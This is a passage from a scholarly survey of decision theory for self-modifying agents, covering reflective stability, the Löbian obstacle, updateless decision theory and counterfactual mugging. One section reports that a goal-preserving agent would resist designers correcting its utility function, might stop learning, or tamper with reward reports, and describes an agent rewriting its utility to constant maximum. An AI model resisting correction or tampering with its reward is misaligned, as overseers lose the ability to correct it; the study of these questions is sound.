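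A resolute agent would avoid the conflict by taking the certain million herself, as she would have told her broker to. She would then face the same objection as the resolute agent at Raiffa's urn, who turns down a gamble because of a risk that has already passed.

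## Reflective consistency and stability: whether a procedure survives self-modification

Self-recommendation concerns a pattern of choices. An agent who could rewrite herself or build a successor would be choosing a process that takes time to run, that other people may be able to read, and about which she can prove some things but not others. She may therefore have reason to replace her procedure even if her theory recommends itself. She may also be unable to approve a copy of it even if she objects to none of its choices.

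### Two definitions

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. The agent might be an artificial intelligence that can edit its own source code, or a person comparing philosophies of decision who cannot change herself. For example, a two-boxer who thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and wishes she were a one-boxer is reflectively inconsistent, even if she cannot change how she decides.

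Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively consistent if it would approve building another agent of its own kind. The agent is reflectively stable "in some regard" if, given the choice, it would build only successors that think similarly in that regard.

The two tests for consistency give the same result for an agent who can evaluate every option and approves only the best, because she approves her own procedure exactly when she prefers no other. The results can differ for an agent who approves options that she knows are not the best, since she may approve her own procedure while ranking another above it. They can also differ for an agent who approves an option only after proving that it is safe, since she may be unable to prove this about a copy of herself even though she has found nothing she likes better.

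From here on, both terms have Arbital's sense, and keeping one's present kind of procedure counts as building another agent of that kind. Stability is the stronger property so long as the agent approves at least one successor. (An agent who approved none would otherwise count as stable in every respect.)

### What a procedure has besides its choices

Suppose two programs always pick the same acts, but one takes an hour over each decision and the other takes a second. Pettigrew and colleagues' test cannot distinguish them, because it ignores the time spent calculating. An agent running the slow program would still replace it with the fast one if she could. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical agent, the Gödel machine, around this kind of change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues explain in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that the machine may rewrite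 any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

An agent who replaces a slow program with a fast one can still be reflectively consistent. She has kept the same kind of procedure if that means one that maximizes expected utility, but not if it means the exact code. A claim about consistency or stability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which feature must survive.

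Other people can also respond to the procedure an agent uses, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. Someone could even reward an agent for running particular code, whatever choices it produces. Pettigrew and colleagues set such effects aside, but they may be the main consideration for an agent deciding whether to rewrite herself.

Finally, the agent may care about her procedure for its own sake. Yudkowsky imagines a causal decision theorist who values clear thinking so much that no amount of money could compensate her for giving it up. She refuses to turn herself into a one-boxer and does not regret refusing. Yudkowsky calls her consistent "only trivially so", because her consistency comes entirely from her attachment to the algorithm. An agent with a strong enough attachment to any procedure, however bad, would be consistent in the same way. Cases in which agents care only about what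 their procedures bring about are more informative.

### The satisficer

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold, whereas a maximizer accepts a plan only if no alternative has a higher expected utility. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 10 can hand over to one of three successors. The figures are illustrative, and they give the expected utility of each handover by the satisficer's own standards:

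| Successor | Expected utility | Does the satisficer approve? |
|---|---|---|
| A satisficer with the same threshold | 11 | yes |
| A maximizer with the same goals | 16 | yes |
| A satisficer with a threshold of 4 | 6 | no |

The satisficer approves a copy of itself, so it is reflectively consistent. But it also approves the maximizer, so it is not reflectively stable in being a satisficer. A maximizer offered the same three successors would approve only the maximizer.

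Reflective consistency shows that a kind of procedure can survive self-modification, while stability guarantees that it will. This difference could matter over many generations. If each satisficer chose with equal probability between building a copy of itself and building a maximizer, and each maximizer built only maximizers, the chance of still having a satisficer after ten handovers would be 1 in 1,024.

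The satisficer's goals may not survive self-modification either. If it wants at least ten paperclips, it may approve a successor that cares only about staples, provided it expects this successor to produce a dozen paperclips along the way. A paperclip maximizer would ordinarily reject that successor, because another maximizer would make more paperclips. Its goal is therefore ordinarily reflectively stable, although it too would accept a change of goal if someone offered enough paperclips in return.

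Under Yudkowsky's definition, it is less clear whether the satisficer is reflectively consistent. It assigns a maximizer a higher expected utility than a copy of itself, which might count as wishing to be a maximizer. But it acts only to reach its threshold, and a copy would reach that too.

### What a causal decision theorist would build

Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would pay to bind herself to taking one box. If she can edit her own algorithm, she doesn't need a separate device to do this. Yudkowsky gives her two options: leave the algorithm as it is, or add an exception that makes her take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor has not yet examined her, adding the exception has the same effect as binding herself. CDT therefore ranks the edited algorithm above itself, and an agent who follows CDT and expects to face such a problem is reflectively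 inconsistent.

Yudkowsky does not claim that the agent would settle on this particular edit, because she might prefer a third algorithm to both. Arbital uses the name *Son of CDT* for whatever algorithm a causal decision theorist would write in this position. Its behavior depends on which predictions she can still influence.

Suppose she can rewrite herself at 7:00 a.m. and will play Newcomb's problem twice that evening, with different predictors. One will read her code at noon, and the other scanned her at 6:00 a.m. and has already prepared the boxes. Her new code will affect the noon prediction, so she writes a successor that takes one box in that game. She cannot affect the earlier prediction, so she has her successor take both boxes in the other game, which by her reckoning gains $1,000. She does this even if the early scan was good enough to reveal what she would write an hour later.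 Her successor therefore follows neither CDT nor a general policy of one-boxing.

The same division appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses a version in which the players are exact copies. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If p is the probability that the other copy cooperates, CDT values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it recommends defecting. If someone can reprogram one of the players after the copying, CDT correctly recommends making it defect. But someone writing an algorithm that will later face its own copy does better to make it cooperate, since both players then get 2 instead of 1. A causal decision theorist who could rewrite herself before being copied would also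 make herself cooperate with her copy.

CDT's successor may be stable, even though CDT is not. When the agent writes it at 7:00, she compares all the programs she could write, including those that would later rewrite themselves. If a later rewrite would improve matters by her standards at 7:00, the best program already includes it. Suppose she wrote a program that took one box by default but went back to ordinary CDT after noon. It would then rewrite itself to take both boxes, the noon predictor would foresee this, and the box would be empty. So she writes a successor that keeps judging changes by their expected effects as of 7:00, and by that standard it has no reason to change.

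This argument is not a theorem, and it assumes that the agent can survey every program and identify the best. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* claims only that CDT's successor and an updateless theory both "seem" reflectively consistent, in different ways. If so, agents that start with different decision theories and improve themselves by their own standards may end up with different ones.

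Arbital compares the reflective stability of decision theories with that of utility functions and prior credences. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he foresees the killings and rates them badly now. A committed killer could refuse a pill that made him peaceful for the same kind of reason. If a self-improving agent misunderstands physics, it will probably correct the mistake as it becomes more capable, because its own goals give it a reason to get physics right. But it judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has. Reflective stability therefore makes a feature durable, whether or not the feature is good.

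### Keeping a goal and keeping a decision rule

The causal decision theorist who rewrites herself at 7:00 wants money before and after, so she gives up her decision rule and keeps her utility function. An agent can also keep its decision rule and change its utility function. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system pursue it too. Everitt and colleagues set out to make this argument precise and find where it fails.

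In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. Each action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that will govern the agent at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a constant factor γ. If u is its utility function and π its policy, there are three ways it might value an action at step t:

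- hedonistic: E[uₜ₊₁ + γ · V(π)]
- ignorant: E[uₜ + γ · V(π)]
- realistic: E[uₜ + γ · V(πₜ₊₁)]

E is the expected value, and V is the value of what follows, calculated in the same way. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Ignorant and realistic agents use their present utility function throughout. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions whatever modification it makes, while the realistic agent predicts that the policy it selects will choose them.

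Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. Because of a bug, it can also enter a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Suppose, to put numbers on the example, that γ is 0.9, that good play earns an average of 0.5 per step and careless play 0.1, and that the program can enter the command while still making one good move. Once its utility is always 1, it has no reason to play well. The three agents assign these values:

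| | Never change the utility function | Change it now |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command. In general, Everitt and colleagues prove that always selecting the constant utility function is optimal for such an agent, because it yields the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ). The agent still maximizes value, but it has lost its original goal. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function.

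The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. It expects to keep playing as well as before, so a modification doesn't change the value it calculates. It might therefore adopt a disastrous policy or damage its own circuitry by accident.

The realistic agent leaves the command alone because it foresees that its later self would play carelessly, and it judges those games by its current utility function. The general theorem is that if the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. If the agent switched to a policy that would choose badly after some observation, the switch would have a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. An optimal agent would therefore not make the switch. Applying this argument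 at each step proves the theorem for the agent's whole future.

Bill Hibbard showed earlier that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that ignorant agents also have such a policy, yet may modify themselves disastrously. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. It still allows the realistic agent to adopt faster code that behaves the same way, or even a policy that would act badly in situations the agent will never reach.

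Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes depends on its actions in the world and not on its modifications to itself. This excludes a predictor who reads the agent's new code and fills a box accordingly, so in their model changing the policy matters only through the actions it produces. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the causal decision theorist's reasons for rewriting herself, even though she too predicts what her later self will do and judges it by her present utilities. The theorem shows when an agent will keep pursuing its original goal, but not that it will keep its decision rule when others respond to the rule.

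Preserving a goal also has drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers specified the utility function wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. And although the chess program will not change its utility function, the theorem does not rule out that it will tamper with the messages that report its reward.

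### The Löbian obstacle

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows the consequences of its modifications. But an agent that builds a successor as capable as itself may be unable to predict what the successor will do, and would then have to trust it based on the rule it follows. For an agent that reasons by formal proof, a result in logic makes such trust hard to justify. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, trace the study of this difficulty to a 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who called it the Löbian obstacle.

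Let T be a consistent formal system that can express arithmetic and statements about its own proofs. An agent performs an act only if it has a proof in T that the act is safe, and it considers building a successor that will follow the same rule.

1. Building the successor is itself an act, so the agent needs a proof in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. The agent cannot list the successor's future acts. But it knows the successor's rule, so it can prove in T that if the successor performs an act b, then there is a proof in T that b is safe.
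3. To conclude that b is safe, it also needs to prove in T that if there is a proof in T that b is safe, then b is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that conditional only if T already proves that b is safe.

The agent can therefore complete the argument only for acts that T already proves safe. If T proved the conditional for every possible act, it would also prove that every act is safe, including the harmful ones, and its proofs would provide no safeguard.

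*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) gives the theorem in its standard form. If Prov(φ) is the statement that T proves φ, then for any sentence φ:

if T ⊢ (Prov(φ) → φ), then T ⊢ φ

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". When φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the conditional amounts to the claim that T is consistent. If T proved this, it would also prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

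The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three facts about provability. If T proves a sentence, T proves that the sentence is provable. T also proves that if a conditional and its antecedent are both provable, so is its consequent. And T proves that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that the sentence is provable. Suppose that T proves Prov(φ) → φ, and let ψ be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Within T, assume that ψ is provable. Then "if ψ is provable, then φ" is provable, and so is the claim that ψ is provable. Together they make φ provable, and by the supposition φ is true. So T proves "if ψ is provable, then φ", and therefore proves ψ. It follows that T proves that ψ is provable, and so T proves φ.

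None of this gives the agent evidence that the successor is dangerous. Someone outside the system who knows that T proves only truths can see that the successor is as safe as the agent. The agent can also accept everything it has done itself, because it had a separate proof for each act, but it has no proof in T that covers all the acts of a process like its own. It has the same problem with its own future. It will stay as it is by default if it needs no proof to keep running, but if leaving its future self in charge counts as an act that needs approval, it cannot approve that either.

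This agent is not necessarily reflectively inconsistent under Yudkowsky's 2010 definition, since it may not wish it had a different algorithm. It still fails the definition used here, because it cannot approve another agent of its own kind.

An agent could approve a successor that relies on a weaker system. If the agent's system consists of T and an extra principle that whatever T proves is true, the agent can prove that a successor relying on T alone will be safe. But that successor can approve only agents that rely on something weaker than T. An agent that started with five such principles, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, could pass control down five times before reaching T. Each successor could prove less than its predecessor, which is the opposite of what an agent seeking to improve itself would want.

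### Ways round the obstacle

The proof of Löb's theorem depends on three facts about provability, so one repair is to reason about agents in a logic that lacks some of them. Standard logics of knowledge have all three, along with the principle that whatever is known is true. If they also contain self-referential sentences like ψ, Löb's theorem and that principle together prove every sentence. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way, and constructs two weaker logics that avoid the problem and still give a defensible account of knowledge and belief.

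A second approach replaces proof with probability. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, although he did not prove that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors. In the same year, Paul Christiano and three co-authors proposed a framework in which a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction, though no real computer could run it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this framework a partial way round the obstacle, and instead requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

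Demski and colleagues use probabilities to prove a positive result in their study of updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that follows UDT does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. They say an agent trusts a later stage of itself if it does not prefer to change that stage in any of a given set of ways. A property "tiles" if an agent is never motivated to change it, because the property then repeats over time like a pattern of tiles. As late as August 2024, *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* reported that no tiling theorem for UDT was known, which left UDT's reflective consistency an open question.

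For UDT 1.1, a version that selects a whole policy at once, Demski and colleagues need only assume that a policy's value is determined by the behaviour that results after any self-modifications. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. The two are therefore equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

They do not find this theorem very satisfying. The agent chooses its response to every possible observation in a single initial calculation, so it never has to trust its later decisions, and no realistic agent could do this calculation. They want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which requires that an agent be able to trust its successor even when it cannot predict what the successor will do.

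The earlier version, UDT 1.0, is closer to this, because it chooses the response to each observation separately. But it can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and is then told that it is in the second round and must press again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it treats its choice in the other round as independent and assigns probability r to that choice being red, pressing red has an expected value of 5r dollars and pressing green 10(1 − r). It therefore presses red whenever r is above ⅔, even though pressing green twice would earn more. An agent that foresaw this would want to modify itself towards UDT 1.1.

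Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume that such coordination problems do not arise. Their most developed theorem for UDT 1.0 also limits each self-modification to one fixed response. It assumes that the agent knows in the abstract that it follows UDT 1.0 but does not know what it will choose, and that it expects the act it will select to be at least as valuable as the best act available. Under these conditions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

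This shows that an agent can trust its later decisions because of the rule that produces them. However, Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the value of the selected act is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call their theorems sketches and conjecture that a more realistic version could build on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims one has not yet proved or refuted. The theorems establish consistency but not stability. An agent that never strictly prefers a modification may still accept one it values equally, and the proofs do not rule this out.

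Another option is to restrict what the agent has to check, which helps with a related limit from the theory of computation. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate can always reach a decision and accept all genuine improvements to a program and nothing else. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. A proposed replacement can be written to run the gate on itself, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the replacement, it scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects it, it scores 1 and is an improvement. Allowing the gate to make random choices does not help, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time.

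A gate could still avoid every bad update by rejecting everything, so this result concerns how much progress an agent can recognize. The Löbian obstacle, by contrast, can prevent an agent from approving even a successor equal to itself. Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees return if the number of proposals is finite and the gate scores each program only on what it does within a fixed amount of computation, since the gate can then run them all. The guarantees apply only to that bounded score, and Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of updates in which every step raises the bounded score and lowers the true one.

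## Endorsement before and after learning the facts

The causal decision theorist who rewrites herself at 7:00 a.m. judges her successor by what she believes and values at 7:00. If she had waited until the afternoon, when she could no longer affect the noon prediction, she would have written a different successor. So a claim that an agent endorses her plan, theory or procedure is incomplete unless it specifies which credences and utilities it is judged by, and at what time. Together these make up a standpoint, which is one of Meacham's perspectives at a specified time.

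### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an honest and reliable predictor called Omega, which has tossed a fair coin. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin landed heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money. She will never meet Omega again, so she has no reputation to protect.

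Before the toss, the two plans are worth:

- pay if asked: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950
- refuse if asked: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

After she learns that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Her utilities have not changed, and she has updated correctly on one fact.

The plan to pay can be better even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. If Omega is equally accurate about payers and refusers, any accuracy above 50.5% is enough. Evidence about the coin also need not reverse the ranking. An agent who is 99% confident of tails still values the plan at 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1.

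Nesov points out that an agent with advance warning could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay. LessWrong, a discussion site on which much of this work appeared, says in its wiki entry on updateless decision theory that followers of CDT and EDT both refuse when Omega asks, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. For CDT, "beforehand" has to mean before Omega examines the agent. If Omega is perfectly accurate and also foresees any binding, the most each would pay to bind herself to paying is:

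| When the chance comes | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega examines her | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| After the examination, before the toss | −$50 | $4,950 |
| After learning that the coin landed tails | −$100 | −$100 |

After the examination, a causal decision theorist regards Omega's forecast as settled, so committing to the plan would only add an even chance of losing $100. She therefore stops endorsing the plan before she learns anything about the coin.

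A reader of Nesov's post offered a more everyday version. Only two tickets remain in a lottery, at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Two other readers said they would pay him. But paying Bob also preserves a friendship, and he might have given you the prize even if you would not have repaid him. Nesov's version removes both complications, so the agent's only reason to pay is a benefit she knows she will not receive.

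### What each agent endorses

An agent who follows EDT and updates on what she learns gets different verdicts from the two standpoints:

| | Judged before the toss | Judged after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Is paying the best plan? | yes | no |
| Would she bind herself to pay? | yes, for up to $4,950 | no |
| Does EDT rank its own strategy first? | no | yes |
| Would she keep her procedure? | no | yes |

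The last column assumes that she expects no more games of this kind. She is not dynamically consistent in the preference sense, because her ranking of the plans reverses. If she is sophisticated and knows about the game in advance, she is dynamically consistent in the behavioural sense, because she foresees that she will refuse and plans accordingly.

An updateless agent pays the $100 after tails. Paying is part of the best plan according to her credences before the toss, and by those same credences she has no need to bind herself and would keep her procedure. But paying loses $100 according to her credences after tails, and a procedure that refused would do better.

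An agent may follow a theory that always ranks plans by the credences she had before learning the result. Whether she is dynamically consistent depends on what counts as her ranking. If it is the theory's ranking, it stays the same when she learns the result. If it is the ranking by expected utility on her present credences, it reverses, and she is consistent only in the behavioural sense. She resembles a resolute chooser, except that she need not have made a plan earlier.

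An agent could also judge using some of what she has learned. According to LessWrong, an agent following Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory considers what she would have committed to given everything she has observed so far. Those observations include the result of the toss, so she refuses.

### Wei Dai's updateless theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed what came to be called updateless decision theory. Dai treats the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S as one of its parts. The agent may be unsure which of the programs P₁, P₂, … is its world, and it has preferences about how each one runs.

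For each output Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over the ways these programs might run if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the output that maximizes

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …)

where E₁ is a complete history of P₁, E₂ is a complete history of P₂, and so on. The calculation takes into account programs that contain something logically equivalent to S, such as a predictor's model of the agent.

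The agent never sets a world's probability to zero because that world conflicts with X. It can safely ignore a world in which nothing depends on how it would respond to X, but the heads world in counterfactual mugging is not such a world, because Omega's forecast there depends on what S returns when told that the coin landed tails.

In Dai's version of the game, the agent starts with $100. If it would pay, it ends up with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it has $100 either way. Paying is therefore $4,950 better, as before. (Dai has Omega ask for the money on heads; the sides are swapped here.)

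An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw it states a probability that the ball will be red, and it earns a score for accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among the remaining balls, which is ½ at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Conditionalization gives the same answers. The agent's score after one sequence of draws does not depend on what it would have said after another, so the policy that is best in advance is also best at each point, as it was for the grower who heard a forecast.

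A fixed prior may not be enough to make earlier and later selves agree. A comment on *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* argues that an updateless evidential agent might not want its successor to follow the same theory. A person's decision to program a machine to do A is probably correlated with other people's decisions, while the machine's own decision to do A, a thousand years later, may instead be correlated with other machines' decisions. If so, the two decisions can have different evidential values even under the same prior, and the person has a reason not to leave the choice to the machine.

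The essay's author replied that any result showing that such agents preserve themselves rests on assumptions, and that this one would have to assume that the earlier and later decisions have the same correlations. The theorem by Demski and colleagues for UDT 1.1 makes a similar assumption, since it lets a policy's value depend only on the resulting behaviour.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham arrived at a similar rule while arguing that agents who cannot bind themselves need not end up like Eve. Write CS for the claim that the agent follows a given comprehensive strategy, and let ic and iu be her initial credences and utilities. The strategy's cohesive expected utility is

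CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

In her present decision problem, the agent should perform the act prescribed by a strategy that maximizes this sum. Like ordinary expected utility, the rule has an evidential and a causal version, depending on how one specifies ic(wᵢ : CS).

The formula applies directly to counterfactual mugging, which Meacham does not discuss. If the agent's initial credence in heads is ½, the evidential version assigns an expected value of $4,950 to the strategy of paying and $0 to the strategy of refusing. The causal version recommends paying only if following that strategy would help cause Omega's forecast.

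Present credences still matter because they are part of the decision problem that a strategy takes as input. A cohesive agent's initial credences determine her strategy, and her present credences determine which part of it applies. If she hears a wet forecast, for example, she plants rice.

Meacham also gives a second formula:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) · [ Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ) ]

Here u is the agent's present utility function, and cr(icᵢ) is her present credence that her initial credences were icᵢ. The two formulas give different results for the woman who at first values only happiness and later values only money. After her values change, she should keep promoting happiness according to the first formula but collect money according to the second.

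Meacham cautiously says that both rules are suitably self-recommending. This is unsurprising because each rule ranks strategies by the quantity its followers maximize. The strategy of refusing is still $100 better by ordinary expected utility after tails.

Dai's agent evaluates the logical consequences of its program returning a certain output, while Meacham's agent evaluates what she should expect, or would bring about, if she followed a certain strategy. The two agents could therefore act differently if Omega used a distant digit of π instead of a coin, a variant that readers of *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* discuss. Suppose Omega asks for money if the digit is odd and pays out if it is even, and the digit is odd. On the usual understanding, the digit is odd in every possibility over which Meacham's credences are defined, so even the agent's initial credences rule out the reward, and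 she should refuse. Dai's agent may begin uncertain about the digit and so may pay, but Dai leaves open how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not settled.

### Which initial credences?

Meacham considers interpreting ic as the agent's actual first credence function, as her ur-prior (the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence), or as the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation. He prefers ur-priors. He finds the agent's actual first credences an uncomfortable choice, because it seems arbitrary to use them rather than, say, her last ones.

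The choice of which credences to use in evaluating a plan can change what an agent should do. Suppose two adults now have the same evidence and the same credences, but the first began life with a credence of ½ that the coin would land heads and the second with a credence of 0.005. If we evaluate the plan to pay by each person's actual first credences, it is worth $4,950 to the first and 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50 to the second. Only the first should then pay, because of a difference in opinions that both abandoned long ago.

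The same thing happens in Gibbard and Harper's problem with transparent boxes if an agent's first credences already reflect what is in the boxes. Taking both boxes is best according to those credences. If her choice were judged by an ur-prior instead, which doesn't include that evidence, the evidential version of cohesive decision theory would have her take one box.

Ur-priors avoid this dependence on biography, but it is harder to say what they are. Some Bayesians hold that all agents have the same ur-prior, while others allow it to vary. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* lists several other interpretations, including one on which an ur-prior represents the agent's own standards for weighing evidence. Those standards can change without new evidence, for example if she comes to value simplicity in a theory more, and the judging standpoint would then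 change too.

An agent who judges without her evidence also has to consider possibilities that she has since ruled out. Another reader of Nesov's post imagined No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent judges from just before the toss, already knowing that she is in Omega's game, she should plan to pay. If she judges before learning which of the two she will meet, and they are equally likely, refusing has the higher expected value, because it earns $10,000 from No-mega while paying earns an average of $4,950 from Omega. From that standpoint, she should plan to pay only if No-mega is less than 49.5% as likely as Omega.

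*In Defense of Open Minded UDT* raises a related worry about "lizard worlds", in which lizards reward agents for updating. It argues that the ways an updating agent can deal with strange hypotheses do not help an updateless agent with this one. However much evidence the updateless agent gathers that she does not live in a lizard world, the rewards there keep their original weight in her calculation.

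The essay also asks how long an agent should keep paying. Suppose Omega returns every week and asks for another $100, citing the same coin toss. The prior still gives heads a probability of ½, so by that standard each payment is as good as the last. After a year of 52 payments, the agent has lost $5,200 by following a plan whose expected value before the toss was $257,400. One reader replied that this is no different from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. The arithmetic does seem to be the same, but the weekly version makes it easier to see how much an agent can lose by never changing standpoint. The essay suggests accepting such offers only finitely many times, or only a fraction of the time.

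### Acting on what one now believes

Several people put to Meacham the natural objection that an agent should choose what seems reasonable according to her present credences, and asked why she should care what seemed reasonable according to her initial ones.

Meacham replies that the answer depends on what "reasonable" means. If a reasonable act is one that maximizes expected utility by the agent's present credences, the objection assumes the theory he is challenging. If a reasonable act is one that cohesive decision theory recommends, the agent is already doing what is reasonable given those credences, since they are part of the decision problem. To someone who is instead asking why anyone should believe cohesive decision theory, Meacham answers that it is justified to the extent that its recommendations are intuitively correct.

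This works against a critic who merely restates the standard theory, but a critic of paying Omega does not need to mention expected utility. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent is certain that paying will leave her $100 poorer and get her nothing in return. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem can at least say that they expect to leave with more money than if they had taken both boxes, but the agent who pays Omega cannot. Meacham's reply gives her no reason to accept a certain loss.

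Intuitions about cases do not clearly support cohesive decision theory either. They favour it when it keeps Eve in the Garden but not when it sends the alcoholic to the bar, and Nesov himself says that, from the agent's position after the toss, paying "seems absurd". Meacham's reply therefore shows that the cohesive theorist's position is coherent, but it does not give an argument for paying.

Dai's agent may have a better answer, because it can still care what happens in the heads world after learning that the coin landed tails. For such an agent, giving up $100 here to gain $10,000 there is not a loss by its own values. Someone who cares only about the money she will actually have cannot use this defence. Nesov tries to exclude a similar defence by stipulating that the coin is deterministic, so that even if there are many parallel worlds, it lands the same way in almost all of them. An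 agent who still pays either values what happens in a merely possible world or accepts a rule that sometimes requires her to act against her present interests.

### Possibilities missing from the prior

An agent's prior cannot assign the right weight to a possibility she has never thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when she becomes aware of such a possibility.

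The example is based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice sees what the other driver does before she chooses, but he perfectly predicts her policy and responds in the way that is best for him. If she would keep going whatever he did, he swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve on seeing him keep going, he keeps going and she gets −1. A crash gives her −10. She therefore adopts the policy of never swerving.

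Then the other driver fails to swerve, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that he might be "crazy", the sort of driver who keeps going whatever she would do. Her options now look like this:

| Alice's policy | Normal driver | Crazy driver | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going regardless | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve once she is aware of crazy drivers | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If p is the prior probability that the driver is crazy, continuing is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if p is above 0.1. But her original prior did not include crazy drivers.

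Macé and colleagues call an updateless agent closed-minded if she ignores the new possibility and sticks to her policy. She is dynamically consistent, but she will crash into every crazy driver. She may even have no policy to follow if she discovers that her planned act is impossible.

An open-minded agent replaces her prior with the one she now thinks she should have had at the outset, then follows the best policy still available by that standard. She does not conditionalize on the other driver's failure to swerve, so she is still updateless. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes the choice as one between the standpoint of Alice's less aware self and the priors she should have had if she had been aware of what she is aware of now, and it favors the latter.

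Being open-minded lets others exploit Alice. If a normal driver foresees that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he can keep going to make her think of them, and she then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always avoid this kind of exploitation and also be optimal by the revised prior. They consider an agent who returns to her old policy whenever revising it would make her exploitable, but they think this gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. On the figures above, such an agent would accept an expected payoff of −5 to deny a normal driver an advantage that would lower her payoff by only 1.

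It remains unclear what prior Alice should have had. Under one popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, learning of a new possibility should not change the ratios between one's credences in the old ones. Suppose someone gives theory T a credence of 0.4 and theory U 0.6, and then thinks of a rival theory V. If she gives V 0.25, she should give T 0.3 and U 0.45. But the rule does not determine how much V should get, and the answer in Alice's case depends entirely on whether the new possibility gets more than 0.1. Critics add that thinking of V might itself be a reason to change one's relative credences in T and U.

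Meacham's work on ur-priors suggests two ways to understand what has happened to her. Perhaps she should have been aware of crazy drivers all along, in which case her ur-prior has not changed and she is correcting a mistake in how she applied it. Or perhaps becoming aware of them changes her ur-prior, and she was not at fault before. On the second view, even a perfectly updateless agent can change her ranking of plans.

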